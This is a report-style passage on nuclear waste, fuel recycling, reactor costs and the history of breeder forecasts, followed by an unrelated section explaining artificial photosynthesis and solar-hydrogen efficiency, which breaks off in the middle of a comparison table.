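How much the volume of waste matters depends partly on its heat, because repository designers leave space between hot canisters to keep the surrounding clay and rock from overheating. Ten times the volume doesn't necessarily require ten times as much tunnel if each canister is cooler, and putting the same waste into fewer canisters saves little space if each one gives off more heat. Storing waste above ground for a century before burial cuts the heat from its main fission products by about 90% and requires no new reactor.

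Most claims about recycling use another measure, radiotoxicity, which is the harm the waste would do if people swallowed or inhaled it. Ordinary spent fuel takes a few hundred thousand years to become no more toxic than the ore it came from. Removing nearly all of its plutonium and minor actinides would cut that to a few hundred years. Advocates base their hopes for shorter-lived waste on this comparison.

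The National Academies call radiotoxicity "a poor metric" for the risk from a repository, because buried waste can harm people only if it reaches them. In suitable rock, with little oxygen in the groundwater, plutonium and the minor actinides hardly dissolve and tend to stick to minerals. The estimated long-term risk comes mostly from a few long-lived fission products that move easily with water, such as iodine-129 and technetium-99. All reactors make about the same amount of these per unit of heat, so getting rid of the plutonium would hardly change the expected dose.

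Radiotoxicity still matters if something bypasses the rock, for example if people drill into the repository long after it has been forgotten. Anyone who considers this the main danger has a good reason to want the plutonium removed. But such an accident is unlikely, and the National Academies found that every fuel cycle they examined would still need a deep repository.

Some advanced reactors would also create waste that nobody has much experience handling. Sodium, which some of them use as a coolant, reacts violently with water, so operators would have to treat used coolant and any fuel containing sodium before burial. Molten-salt reactors, which dissolve their fuel in hot liquid salt, produce radioactive gases and salts that engineers are only beginning to learn to turn into stable solids.

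Many molten-salt designs run on thorium, a metal more abundant than uranium. Such a reactor needs less than a tonne of thorium per gigawatt-year. The National Academies say thorium fuel is about as toxic as uranium fuel in both the short and the long term, because it contains other long-lived atoms. They reject the claim, often made by enthusiasts, that thorium leaves much less hazardous waste.

### The dispute over small reactors

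In *Nuclear waste from small modular reactors* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022), Lindsay Krall, Allison Macfarlane and Rodney Ewing studied three small reactor designs, cooled by water, sodium and molten salt respectively. They estimated that small reactors would produce 2 to 30 times as much waste by volume as large ones for the same energy.

They argue that a small core loses more neutrons because it has more surface for its volume. Designers must use more enriched fuel or accept a lower burnup, and the escaping neutrons make the surrounding steel and other materials radioactive. The study found the largest increases in this kind of waste and much smaller ones in spent fuel, so quoting "30 times" without that distinction makes the result sound worse than it is.

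NuScale, which develops the water-cooled design, replied that the study had overestimated its reactor's spent fuel by using an outdated, less powerful version. Figures listed by the National Academies support the company on this point. They give a burnup of 41 to 60 megawatt-days per kilogram for the current version and 49 for a large reactor. Allowing for NuScale's slightly lower efficiency, the current version would produce between 15% less and 24% more spent fuel than a large reactor, whereas Krall and her colleagues had estimated about 70% more.

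Researchers at Argonne and Idaho national laboratories later compared three small reactors that developers hoped to build soon, including Natrium and the Xe-100. They found the waste broadly comparable with that from large reactors, though better on some measures and worse on others. The designs differ from those in the earlier study, so both results can be right. Neutron leakage is a disadvantage of small cores, but designers can offset much of it. No single multiple for waste applies to all small reactors.

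The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, argues in *From Reactors to Repositories* (2024) that the United States can safely store the new kinds of spent fuel for now, since it has already stored fuel from older gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors. That is a reasonable answer to worries about the next few decades, but it leaves permanent disposal unsolved.

### Why the full benefit takes so long

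The National Academies expect that recycling and transmutation would have to operate continuously for "many decades to more than a century" to deliver their full benefit. American power plants had accumulated about 86,000 tonnes of spent fuel at the time of their report, and they add about 2,000 tonnes a year. Plutonium and minor actinides make up 1.2% of spent fuel, which amounts to about 1,000 tonnes in the existing stock and another 24 tonnes each year.

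A one-gigawatt burner splits about a tonne of heavy atoms a year. If it also made half a tonne of new plutonium a year, an illustrative figure, the country would need almost 50 burners just to keep up with the plutonium from its existing reactors. With 75 burners, it would need about another 75 years to work through the old stock, after the decades it took to build them. Even then, the burners would have several hundred tonnes of plutonium in their cores, and most of it would become waste if the country stopped recycling.

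Recycling also creates a security risk for as long as it continues. The plutonium in ordinary spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, which make it very hard to steal or divert. Reprocessing removes most of that protection, and the separated material then passes through factories, storage sites and transport. Having reprocessing plants would also bring a country closer to being able to make nuclear weapons. Inspectors can reduce these risks, but the National Academies still judge them greater than those of direct disposal. Even without recycling, the more highly enriched uranium fuel that many advanced reactors need would create a similar but smaller risk.

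The committee therefore recommended that the United States keep the once-through cycle for the foreseeable future and continue research on the alternatives. Almost all the reactor developers it heard from planned to use their fuel only once, at least to begin with.

### What countries had built by late 2026

No country has yet combined repeated recycling of plutonium with the destruction of minor actinides in fast reactors. Russia has come closest. It runs two industrial-size fast reactors, the BN-600 and BN-800, and is building a third, the lead-cooled BREST-OD-300, with fuel and reprocessing plants on the same site. The fuel plant started up in December 2024, but Rosatom, the state nuclear company, has delayed the reactor's launch from 2026 to 2029 because more research was needed, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the whole site works, it will be the first good test of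 a closed cycle in one place.

India's 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor sustained its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, after more than twenty years of construction. It was originally due to begin operating in 2010. IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) reports that the plant that will reprocess its fuel is now due in December 2029, fifteen years late. Until then, the reactor can make plutonium but can't recycle it. In August, a government reply to parliament reprinted by Aviation & Defence Universe (2026) still counted the reactor among the capacity India would add by 2031–32.

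China's progress is harder to judge. Zhang (2023), in *China started operation of its first CFR-600 breeder reactor*, reported that the country's first 600-megawatt fast reactor was running at low power by mid-2023 but was still not connected to the grid that October. Builders began a second reactor in December 2020 and expected to finish it in 2026, but World Nuclear Association's *XIAPU 2* lists no electricity output for it. China plans to follow them with a commercial model of 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese fast reactor begins high-power operation*.

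Accelerator-driven systems are at a much earlier stage. CERN Courier's *High-power linac shows promise for accelerator-driven reactors* (2021) reports that a Chinese prototype of an accelerator's first section reached its design beam power of 205 kilowatts in 2021. Its 10-milliamp current is almost enough for the 12-megawatt beam calculated earlier, but each proton would have to carry about 50 times as much energy. China plans to start a one-megawatt prototype reactor at Huizhou in 2027, according to Rincón Educativo's *China is to launch a prototype reactor that converts nuclear waste* (2026). A reactor of that size would split at most about a kilogram of heavy atoms a year, a small fraction of the minor actinides from one large reactor. Belgium is building the first part of the accelerator for a larger project, MYRRHA.

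The once-through cycle is much closer to completion. In October 2026 Finland licensed the world's first repository for spent fuel, on the island of Olkiluoto. The operator, Posiva, will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in bedrock tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2026). The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). At about two tonnes per canister, a year's fuel from a one-gigawatt reactor would fill eleven canisters.

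Posiva has not yet buried any fuel. It still has to finish its tests and pass a final inspection, and it has given no starting date. Preparing the repository has already taken more than 40 years, and Posiva expects to be filling it until the 2120s.

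## Past forecasts for nuclear recycling, and whether less waste would make nuclear power cheaper

Recycling could multiply the energy from each tonne of mined uranium but barely change the price of nuclear electricity, because fuel and waste make up only about 6% of the cost of power from a new American plant. The stronger argument for recycling is that less waste might weaken opposition to new reactors.

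### Where the money goes

The most recent American evidence on construction costs comes from the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Two new reactors began operating there in 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of $35 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Center for Sustainable Systems (2026). Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), the investment bank's annual cost comparison, uses Vogtle to estimate that power from a new American reactor costs $175 to $255 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The estimate spreads the cost of building, financing and running the plant over all the electricity it generates. Power from an efficient new gas plant costs $51 to $129 per MWh.

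Old reactors produce far cheaper power because their owners paid for construction long ago. *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, gives an average cost of $31.76 per MWh for 2023. That figure excludes interest, depreciation and the cost of storing spent fuel.

| Dollars per MWh | Existing plants, 2023 | New plant, rough split |
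|---|---|---|
| Building and financing | not counted | 176 |
| Operation and upkeep | 26.4 | 26 |
| Fuel | 5.3 | 12 |
| Waste disposal | not counted | 1 |
| Total | 31.8 | 215 |

The right-hand column breaks down the midpoint of Lazard's range. Lazard found that a 25% change in fuel prices moves the total by about $3, which implies a fuel cost of about $12. Operation and upkeep are assumed to cost the same as at existing plants, and the waste figure is a fee that American utilities used to pay. Construction and financing account for the rest.

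Power from a new reactor costs $125 per MWh more than gas power at $90, the middle of Lazard's range. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so the abatement cost is about $310 a tonne, well above the EPA's estimate of $230 in harm per tonne. If the cost of capital fell from 7.7% to 4.2% for both plants, the abatement cost would fall to about $140 a tonne, based on Lazard's figures.

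The US Energy Information Administration is more optimistic. Its *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) projects about $88 per MWh for advanced reactors entering service in 2031, after tax credits, compared with $77 for gas. That would put the abatement cost at only $26 a tonne, but taxpayers would bear part of the cost through the credits. The gas figure also assumes a 2024 rule that limits how many hours new gas plants can run. Without the rule, gas power costs about $56 per MWh, and the abatement cost rises to roughly $80 a tonne.

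### The most that free disposal or free uranium could save

Under a 1982 law, American utilities paid the federal government $1 for each MWh of nuclear power, and the government promised to start taking their spent fuel by 1998. It never did, and a court made it stop collecting the fee in 2014. If a nuclear plant displaces gas power, which emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, abolishing a $1 fee lowers the abatement cost by $2.50 a tonne. American operators have had that saving since 2014.

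The fee may have been too low. Congress never raised it for inflation, and $1 in 1983 is worth more than $3 today. In the court case, the Energy Department's projections for the waste fund ranged from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus, so nobody knows precisely what disposal will cost. But even a fee of $5 would add only $12.50 a tonne.

Uranium costs more than waste disposal, but still not much. The once-through cycle needs 188 tonnes of natural uranium per gigawatt-year, or about 21 grams per MWh. At a round price of $200 a kilogram, that costs $4.30 per MWh. A breeder reactor would save nearly all of this, lowering the abatement cost by about $11 per tonne of CO2. If all fuel costs disappeared, including enrichment and fabrication, the abatement cost would fall by $30 per tonne.

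Breeders also have to be nearly as cheap to build as ordinary reactors. A breeder that cost 10% more to build would add about $18 per MWh to the cost of electricity, more than the whole fuel bill. Uranium would have to cost about $820 a kilogram, four times the price assumed here, for the uranium savings to cover that.

Construction improvements could save far more. Lazard's low estimate reflects a 30% saving between Vogtle's first new reactor and its second. That reduced the cost by $80 per MWh, eighty times the old waste fee.

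### What recycling adds to the bill

The National Academies found that for existing American reactors, the once-through cycle costs less than any cycle that includes reprocessing. The difference is fairly small per unit of electricity. A kilogram of ordinary fuel produces about 400 MWh, so reprocessing at $1,000 a kilogram costs $2.50 per MWh. Recycling the fuel once reduces the need for new uranium by 11% to 20%, which saves at most 90 cents per MWh. MOX fuel needs little or no enrichment, but the savings are roughly canceled by the high cost of making it.

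Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard reached a similar result in a detailed 2003 study, *The Economics of Reprocessing versus Direct Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. They calculated that recycling would add $1.30 per MWh to the cost of electricity, after allowing for cheaper disposal, and that uranium would have to cost more than $360 a kilogram (over $600 in today's money) before recycling paid for itself.

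Bunn and colleagues deliberately chose a low price for reprocessing. Japan's Rokkasho plant is projected to cost about 15 trillion yen over its lifetime to reprocess 32,000 tonnes of fuel, or roughly $3,000 a kilogram. At that price, reprocessing alone would add $7.50 per MWh to the cost of nuclear electricity and $19 to the cost of avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide by replacing gas. The increase is a small share of the cost of electricity from a new reactor, so cost is not a decisive objection if recycling has large benefits of another kind.

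### Waste as a political obstacle

California's 1976 ban on new reactors is the clearest example of waste blocking their construction. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting the state's argument that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste could become an economic burden. A reprocessing plant alone would not lift the ban, because recycling still leaves waste that needs a deep repository. A repository like Finland's, which takes unrecycled fuel, might be enough to lift it.

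Legislators can also repeal such restrictions without any progress on waste. Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia did so between 2016 and 2022, although the country still had no repository. In the nine years after Wisconsin's repeal, nobody began building a reactor there.

Sweden is a better example for advocates of recycling. A 1977 law barred utilities from loading fuel into new reactors until they had shown how they would deal with the waste. The utilities signed reprocessing contracts in France and drew up a plan to bury the remaining waste, and in 1979 the government let them proceed. Recycling had removed a legal obstacle. Sweden later abandoned recycling in favor of burying spent fuel directly, and its reactors kept running.

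In Finland, progress on waste disposal did not keep a new reactor from running far over budget. Parliament approved the Olkiluoto repository in principle in 2001 and a new reactor at the same site in 2002. The reactor was supposed to cost about €3 billion and open in 2009, but it cost around €11 billion and began regular production in 2023. The Center for Sustainable Systems counts only two new nuclear projects in the United States since 1990, both in states without a ban like California's. They are Vogtle, in Georgia, and a plant in South Carolina that its owners abandoned after spending $9 billion.

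Waste does affect public opinion. In a 2008 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, about four in ten opponents of nuclear power said they would support it if there were a safe, permanent solution for the waste. But people are poor at predicting their reactions to hypothetical events, and many would not believe an announcement that engineers had found such a solution. Gallup also found that American support for nuclear power rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025, even though the country was no closer to opening a repository.

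Local opposition is harder to overcome. In Japan's 1992 Delphi survey, experts predicted that a way to dispose of solidified high-level waste would be in practical use by 2009. Yokoo lists this topic as unrealised because of a "social problem", whereas most of the others on the list failed for technical reasons. Japan is still looking for a disposal site. Reprocessing produces this waste, so Japan, though committed to recycling, met the same opposition as countries that bury spent fuel without reprocessing it.

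Waste could also matter if objections to it led to the closure of reactors that are already cheap to run. The Nuclear Energy Institute counts 13 American reactors that shut early and together generated 85 million MWh a year. Replacing that output with gas would emit about 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually. But the institute attributes most of the closures in the past decade at least partly to market pressures, such as cheap gas.

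### Seventy years of forecasts

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the most famous nuclear forecast when he told science writers in New York that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He didn't name a technology. His son and a biographer later said he meant fusion, which the commission was then studying in secret, but most people assumed he meant ordinary reactors. Either way, he has been wrong so far. He also gave no price, no probability and no date beyond the next generation. As the cost table shows, cheap fuel could never have been enough, because even with free fuel a reactor's owner would still have to recover nearly all of the cost.

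Later forecasts were more specific and easier to score.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| President Nixon, 1971: a successful American demonstration breeder | 1980 | Congress ended the project in 1983, before anyone had built the reactor |
| US Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s: about 1,000 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity | 2000 | About 100 gigawatts, with no commercial breeders |
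| French nuclear officials, 1970s: hundreds of breeders the size of Superphénix worldwide | 2000 | None in operation |
| Japanese planners: the Rokkasho reprocessing plant | 1997 | In 2024 the owner postponed completion for the 27th time |

These are well-known failures, so we can't use them to fairly estimate how often nuclear forecasts succeed. But governments and nuclear agencies were wrong about breeders by decades, even with access to the best engineers. Their optimism about ordinary reactors made the error worse, because they expected a huge fleet to use up the cheap uranium.

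The predicted uranium shortage never came. The price reached about $43 a pound in 1978, more than $200 in today's money, and fell below $10 in the early 1990s. Mining companies had found more ore, and utilities had cancelled many of the reactors that would have used it. Known resources are now nearly 8 million tonnes, enough for about 130 years at the current rate of use. A large nuclear expansion would shorten that, but it would also give companies a reason to look for more.

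France's Superphénix breeder suffered a sodium leak, other faults and long legal disputes. In its lifetime it generated less electricity than it could have produced in one year at full power. It finally worked well in 1996, and its defenders argue that the government closed it the next year for political reasons, after the Greens joined the governing coalition. Both sides have a point, but cheap uranium had already removed the main economic reason to keep it running.

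Japan's Monju breeder did worse, running for about 250 days in 22 years before the government gave up on it in 2016. It first supplied electricity in August 1995. That December a sodium leak caused a fire, and the operators edited a video to play down the leak. Monju restarted in 2010, but a refuelling machine soon fell into the reactor vessel. Its sodium is now due to go to a treatment plant planned for the port of Workington in north-west England, according to a local news report that the anti-nuclear campaigner mariannewildart (2026) reposted in *Lightening Fast Approvals for Japanese Nuclear Waste Plant in Workington*.

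These failures suggest that a first large fast reactor takes much longer to become reliable than its builders expect. They do not prove that fast reactors cannot work, since Russia's BN-600 has generated power since 1980 despite its own sodium leaks.

### The American revival of 2025 and 2026

The United States reprocessed a little commercial fuel until the early 1970s. President Carter banned reprocessing in 1977 because of the weapons risk. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but companies still found recycling unprofitable.

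Interest has now returned. A 2024 law aims to speed up reactor licensing, and President Trump signed a set of executive orders in May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In January 2026 the Department of Energy asked states to propose sites for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could make fuel, reprocess it and manage the waste. It received 28 applications from 26 states and chose five finalists in July. The department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) says a campus could attract up to $50 billion of investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs.

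On 1 December the department announced that it was moving ahead with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, which will now begin drafting host agreements (Patel, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks*, 2026). Orrick's *DOE Selects Five Finalist States for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses* (2026) describes the July agreements as non-binding. The department originally expected the first facilities to open in 2027, but the December announcement gave no timeline, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*.

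In the autumn the department also awarded research money for fuel containing plutonium and other heavy elements from spent fuel. Eight projects will share up to $50 million, including $6.8 million for Oklo, a California reactor company, according to World Nuclear News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026). The programme aims to cut the time it takes to qualify a new fuel from decades to less than seven years. The awards are useful, but $50 million is less than 0.2% of what Vogtle cost.

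Private companies have announced larger plans. In 2025 Oklo said it would spend up to $1.68 billion on a fuel centre in Tennessee, including a recycling plant that would start producing fuel by the early 2030s. Newcleo, based in France, wants to build a lead-cooled fast reactor and a MOX factory in the United States. It has sent the nuclear regulator a plan for discussing each project before it applies for a licence (nuclear-news' *Newcleo Takes Key Step Towards MOX Fuel Manufacturing Facility In US* (2026)). Curio, a Washington company developing its own recycling process, agreed in November to work with Newcleo on supplying material for the factory (nuclear-news' *Newcleo And Curio Announce Collaboration To Advance Recycled Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2026)). Newcleo has a similar arrangement with the fusion company Shine (World Nuclear News' *Shine, Newcleo join up to close nuclear fuel cycle*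 (2026)).

None of these companies has opened a commercial recycling plant, and earlier American attempts are discouraging. In 2007 the Bush administration paid for studies of eleven possible recycling sites, but the Obama administration cancelled the programme two years later. The government also began building a MOX factory in South Carolina in 2007 to use up plutonium from weapons. It abandoned the half-finished building in 2018, after the estimated cost rose from under $5 billion to about $17 billion.

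### The best case for recycling

Advocates could accept all these cost figures and still favour recycling because it would make the country's fuel supply more secure. Until recently, Russia was the only commercial supplier of the more highly enriched uranium that many advanced reactors need. Some of these reactors could start up on recycled plutonium instead. James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, argues that using existing material would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and speed up deployment of advanced reactors.

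*U.S. Department of Energy shortlists five states for nuclear sites* puts the American stock of spent fuel at almost 100,000 tonnes, containing about 1,000 tonnes of plutonium. That is enough for the first fuel loads of nearly 200 reactors the size of Superphénix. If a shortage of enriched fuel would otherwise delay new reactors by years, recycled fuel could be worth paying an extra few dollars per MWh for. But more enrichment plants would also solve the shortage, probably sooner, because companies already know how to build them.

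The campuses are also a new way to address local opposition. Nevada fought for decades against the repository Congress had imposed on it at Yucca Mountain, whereas 26 states applied to host a campus. The finalists agreed to accept waste from around the country in return for federal help and jobs, according to the Associated Press' *Utah is a finalist for Energy Department nuclear campus, including waste storage* (2026). Survey experiments by Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma found that Americans were more willing to accept a repository if it came with a research laboratory or a reprocessing plant.

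So recycling might help solve the waste problem by making a site attractive to states, even if it did little to the waste itself. This is the most persuasive political argument for recycling, but the states' willingness to host a site is still largely untested. Carmen Valdez of HEAL Utah, an environmental group, told KSL that Utahns do not want to be "the nation's dumping ground", and Utah could still withdraw.

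A host state would also have to store most of the waste for a very long time. Russia is considering a reprocessing plant with an initial capacity of 400 tonnes a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia planning 'high-capacity' nuclear fuel reprocessing plant* (2026). The United States would need five plants of that size just to keep up with the 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel its reactors discharge each year.

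## How artificial photosynthesis works and what limits it

Some laboratory cells for artificial photosynthesis store a fifth of the energy in the sunlight they receive as hydrogen, but they are small and wear out quickly. A 100-square-metre outdoor array ran for more than two years but stored less than 1% of the energy. Devices that make carbon-based fuels are less advanced.

### From sunlight to hydrogen

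The device first absorbs light in a semiconductor, the type of material used in solar panels. A photon (a particle of light) with enough energy lifts an electron to a higher energy level and leaves behind a positively charged vacancy, or hole. The minimum energy for this is the band gap, measured in electronvolts (eV). One eV is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a voltage difference of one volt.

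The electron and the hole must then reach different places on the surface before they meet again and lose their energy. In titanium dioxide, nearly 60% of the pairs recombine within about 25 billionths of a second, according to Talebkeikhah, Ahmadi Rad and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond SrTiO3*, whereas the chemical reactions at the surface take a millionth of a second or longer. Researchers therefore add cocatalysts to the surface, tiny particles of metal or metal oxide that draw the charges apart and speed up the reactions.

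At the surface, the holes take electrons from water, which releases oxygen and protons:

2H₂O → O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻

The electrons that the light set free then join the protons to make hydrogen:

4H⁺ + 4e⁻ → 2H₂

The oxygen reaction is slower than the hydrogen reaction because forming a molecule of oxygen requires removing four electrons from water, while forming a molecule of hydrogen takes only two. In a device that makes carbon-based fuel, the electrons and protons combine with carbon dioxide instead of forming hydrogen.

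Hydrogen and oxygen can also turn back into water on the same surface. Rhodium, a good catalyst for making hydrogen, speeds up this reverse reaction too. *Photocatalytic water splitting for large-scale solar-to-chemical energy conversion and storage* (Hisatomi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes coating the rhodium with chromium oxide, which blocks the reverse reaction but still lets hydrogen form.

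### Why 1.23 volts is not enough

Splitting a mole of water (18 grams) takes at least 237,130 joules and moves two moles of electrons, each with a charge of 96,485 coulombs. The minimum voltage is therefore

237,130 / (2 × 96,485) = 1.23 volts

A device needs more than this voltage to make hydrogen at a useful rate, because the extra voltage drives the slow oxygen reaction and pushes current through the liquid. Even the efficient electrolysis cells in a recent German experiment ran at about 1.6 volts each. The semiconductor also loses some energy before the charges reach the water. Talebkeikhah and colleagues conclude that a single light absorber typically needs a band gap of 1.8 to 2.4 eV.

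A wide band gap wastes light, because photons with less energy than the gap pass through. A semiconductor with a 2.4 eV gap can use violet, blue and some green light but no yellow, red or infrared. Strontium titanate with a little added aluminium, the best-studied particle for splitting water, has an even wider gap. It uses about 96% of the photons it receives at certain ultraviolet wavelengths, but ultraviolet makes up only a few per cent of sunlight, so it stores just 0.65% of the energy in sunlight.

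Stacking two semiconductors avoids much of this problem. The upper one absorbs the bluer light, the lower one absorbs the redder light, and their voltages add up. Plants also absorb light in two stages. Each electron in the circuit then needs two photons instead of one, but most of the highly efficient devices use this arrangement.

### Measuring the efficiency

Solar-to-hydrogen efficiency is the share of incoming sunlight energy that ends up stored in the hydrogen:

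efficiency = (J × 1.23 volts × f) / P

J is the current per unit of area, f is the fraction of that current that makes hydrogen, and P is the power of the light falling on the same area. Full sun delivers 100 milliwatts per square centimetre. If all the current makes hydrogen, an efficiency of 10% requires 10/1.23, or about 8.1 milliamps per square centimetre.

A square metre of such a device would make about 3 grams of hydrogen an hour in full sun, or 6 kilograms a year in a very sunny place. Producing 50 million tonnes a year, the amount in the invented forecast for 2045, would take about 8,200 square kilometres of these devices. The same output would take about 110,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Bulgaria, at 0.76%, the best efficiency of the 100-square-metre array.

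The formula also helps in comparing claims. Martínez, Ohlmann and colleagues reported the outdoor record, set by a German module, in *Photovoltaic water electrolysis reaching 31.3% solar-to-H2 conversion efficiency* (2026). They calculated the 31.3% with 1.48 volts, which counts all the heat that burning the hydrogen would release. With the usual 1.23 volts, the efficiency is 26%. Both figures count only direct sunlight as input, because the module's lenses can't focus light from the rest of the sky. An earlier indoor system reached 30%, which is probably still the better result if its makers used 1.23 volts.

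Some published efficiencies are calculated, not measured. *Photocatalytic Water Splitting in GeC/ReS2 van der Waals Heterostructures* (2026) gives a calculated efficiency of 60.68% for a stretched two-layer material. Reaching it in full sun would take a current of about 49 milliamps per square centimetre. Each electron needs 1.23 eV, and sunlight contains only enough photons with at least that energy to produce about 40 milliamps per square centimetre, so no device in which one photon moves one electron could reach 60.68%.

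### Particles in water or on sheets

In the simplest design, each grain of a powder makes both hydrogen and oxygen on its own. *Impacts of photocatalytic hydrogen production on the European energy system* (2025) describes a hypothetical system in which the grains float in flat plastic bags 300 metres long and 12 metres wide, filled with 5 to 10 centimetres of water. These bags could be very cheap to make.

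Hisatomi and colleagues doubt that loose powder would work well on a large scale. Even a centimetre of water weighs 10 kilograms per square metre, the grains sink unless they are stirred, and filtering out worn grains takes time and energy. Their group, led by Kazunari Domen, fixes the grains to glass sheets instead. A film of water only a tenth of a millimetre thick is enough, because the gas still escapes easily.

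Domen's group built the 100-square-metre array this way, from 1,600 panels of strontium titanate. Nishiyama, Yamada and colleagues (2021) described it in *Photocatalytic solar hydrogen production from water on a 100m2-scale*. The 0.76% efficiency was a peak, reached over half an hour at the end of summer. *Impacts of photocatalytic hydrogen production on the European energy system* puts the array's output at around 500 litres of hydrogen a day, or about 42 grams. On a day with 4 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre, that would be an average efficiency of about 0.35%.

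Particles have done much better under concentrated light. In 2023 a group at the University of Michigan reached an efficiency of 9.2%, according to pv magazine's *Photocatalytic water splitting with 9.2% solar-to-hydrogen efficiency* (2023). The light kept the catalyst, a layer of gallium nitride and indium gallium nitride nanowires, at about 75°C. The heat helps water split faster and makes the hydrogen and oxygen less likely to recombine.

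The 9.2% came from a laboratory test. Outdoors, a wafer 4 centimetres square reached 6.2% under concentrated sunlight. *Innovative strategies to significantly boost photocatalytic hydrogen production* gives the intensity as about 160 times that of normal sunlight. Collecting that much light takes a lens of about a quarter of a square metre that follows the sun, so concentrating the light reduces the amount of semiconductor needed but not the amount of land.

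Another approach is to make the two gases in separate containers. *A scalable solar-driven photocatalytic system for separated H2 and O2 production*, published in 2025, describes a system in which one kind of particle makes hydrogen and another makes oxygen. Dissolved iodine compounds carry electrons between them. The system reached an efficiency of 2.47% in the laboratory and averaged 1.21% during a week outdoors. Most particle systems are still below 1%.

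### Photoelectrochemical cells

In a photoelectrochemical cell, the semiconductor is an electrode in contact with the liquid, so hydrogen and oxygen form at different electrodes. Akira Fujishima and Kenichi Honda published the first demonstration in 1972. When they shone light on a titanium dioxide crystal, water split, releasing oxygen at the crystal and hydrogen at a platinum electrode wired to it.

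Efficiency has risen considerably since then, but slowly. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a record of 12% stood for 18 years until a government laboratory reached 16.2% in 2016. Two years later, a team from Germany, Britain and the United States reached 19.3%. *Artificial photosynthesis* (Atwater, 2023) describes the team's cell, a stack of gallium indium phosphide and gallium arsenide with rhodium and ruthenium oxide catalysts. The cell achieved 85% of the theoretical limit for its pair of semiconductors, so further gains in efficiency would matter less than cheaper materials and a longer life.

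Efficient cells need an acidic or alkaline solution, which corrodes most good semiconductors. A thin layer of titanium dioxide can protect them, but any flaw lets the solution through. In strong acid, the only reasonably stable catalysts for making oxygen contain iridium or ruthenium, which are rare.

Other groups have tried cheaper light absorbers. Researchers at Imperial College London, in *UK-led breakthrough offers path to stable, low-cost solar hydrogen production*, report 5% efficiency with carbon-based electrodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A standalone bismuth vanadate-silicon artificial leaf achieving 8.4% efficiency for hydrogen production*, combined bismuth vanadate, an oxide, with a silicon solar cell that supplies the missing voltage. Bismuth vanadate can produce at most 7.5 milliamps per square centimetre in full sun, which corresponds to a maximum efficiency of 9.2%,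 so the 8.4% cell is already close to the limit.

Perovskites, a family of crystals that includes some very good solar-cell materials, can reach much higher efficiencies. Peleg (2025) reports in *Perovskite-based photoelectrodes to enable modular artificial photosynthesis devices* that a Korean group used them in a module that held an efficiency of 11.2%. But the most efficient perovskites usually contain lead and break down in water, so any leak in the casing can ruin the device.

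### Solar panels wired to an electrolyser

An electrolyser can run on electricity from any source, including ordinary solar panels. Talebkeikhah and colleagues give the overall efficiency of this combination as 15% to 20%. The German module is more efficient because it focuses sunlight on four stacked-layer solar cells, each 7 square millimetres. The solar cells connect directly to two electrolysis cells on the other side of a copper plate.

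Keeping the solar cells dry avoids much of the corrosion and means that only a small part of the plant has to handle gas. A typical modern electrolyser runs at about 2 amps per square centimetre, some 250 times the current density of a direct device that is 10% efficient in full sun. The direct device would therefore need catalysts, seals and gas pipes over about 250 times the area to make hydrogen at the same rate. Supporters of direct devices hope that a single cheap sheet can replace the panel, the wiring and the electrolyser. That is plausible for particle systems, but most of the efficient photoelectrochemical cells already contain materials as expensive as those in a solar cell.

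Researchers disagree about whether solar panels wired to an electrolyser count as artificial photosynthesis. *Single-crystalline BaxSr1-xTaO2N solid-solution photocatalyst with low defect concentrations for solar-driven water splitting* uses the term only for particles and photoelectrochemical cells. Atwater calls panels with electrolysis an "indirect" route to solar fuel. This report does not count them as artificial photosynthesis because they make electricity first, and the owner could unplug the electrolyser and sell that electricity instead. The distinction is less clear for devices such as the bismuth vanadate leaf, which have a solar cell built in.

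A forecast depends heavily on whether the definition of artificial photosynthesis includes wired panels. If it does, the technology passed 15% efficiency years ago, uses products already on sale, and has cost records that an analyst can extend with Wright's law. Otherwise, it has no product and no cost trend. The German record comes from wired panels, so it isn't evidence that catalyst sheets will soon be ready. Panels with electrolysers are also the main competitor, since a direct device would be worth building only if it made hydrogen more cheaply.

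### Efficiency, lifetime and size in one device

The table compares devices on the usual 1.23-volt basis. Liu and colleagues report the figures for both sizes of their leaf and cite the results for the nickel-cased and perovskite–silicon cells.

| Device | Area | Efficiency | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strontium titanate sheets, Japan | 100 m² | 0.76% at peak | two to three years |
| Particles in separate containers | 693 cm² | 1.2% | one week |
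| Bismuth vanadate leaf | 0.126 cm² | 8.4% | 520 hours for the main electrode |
| The same leaf, enlarged | 306 cm² | 2.7% | – |
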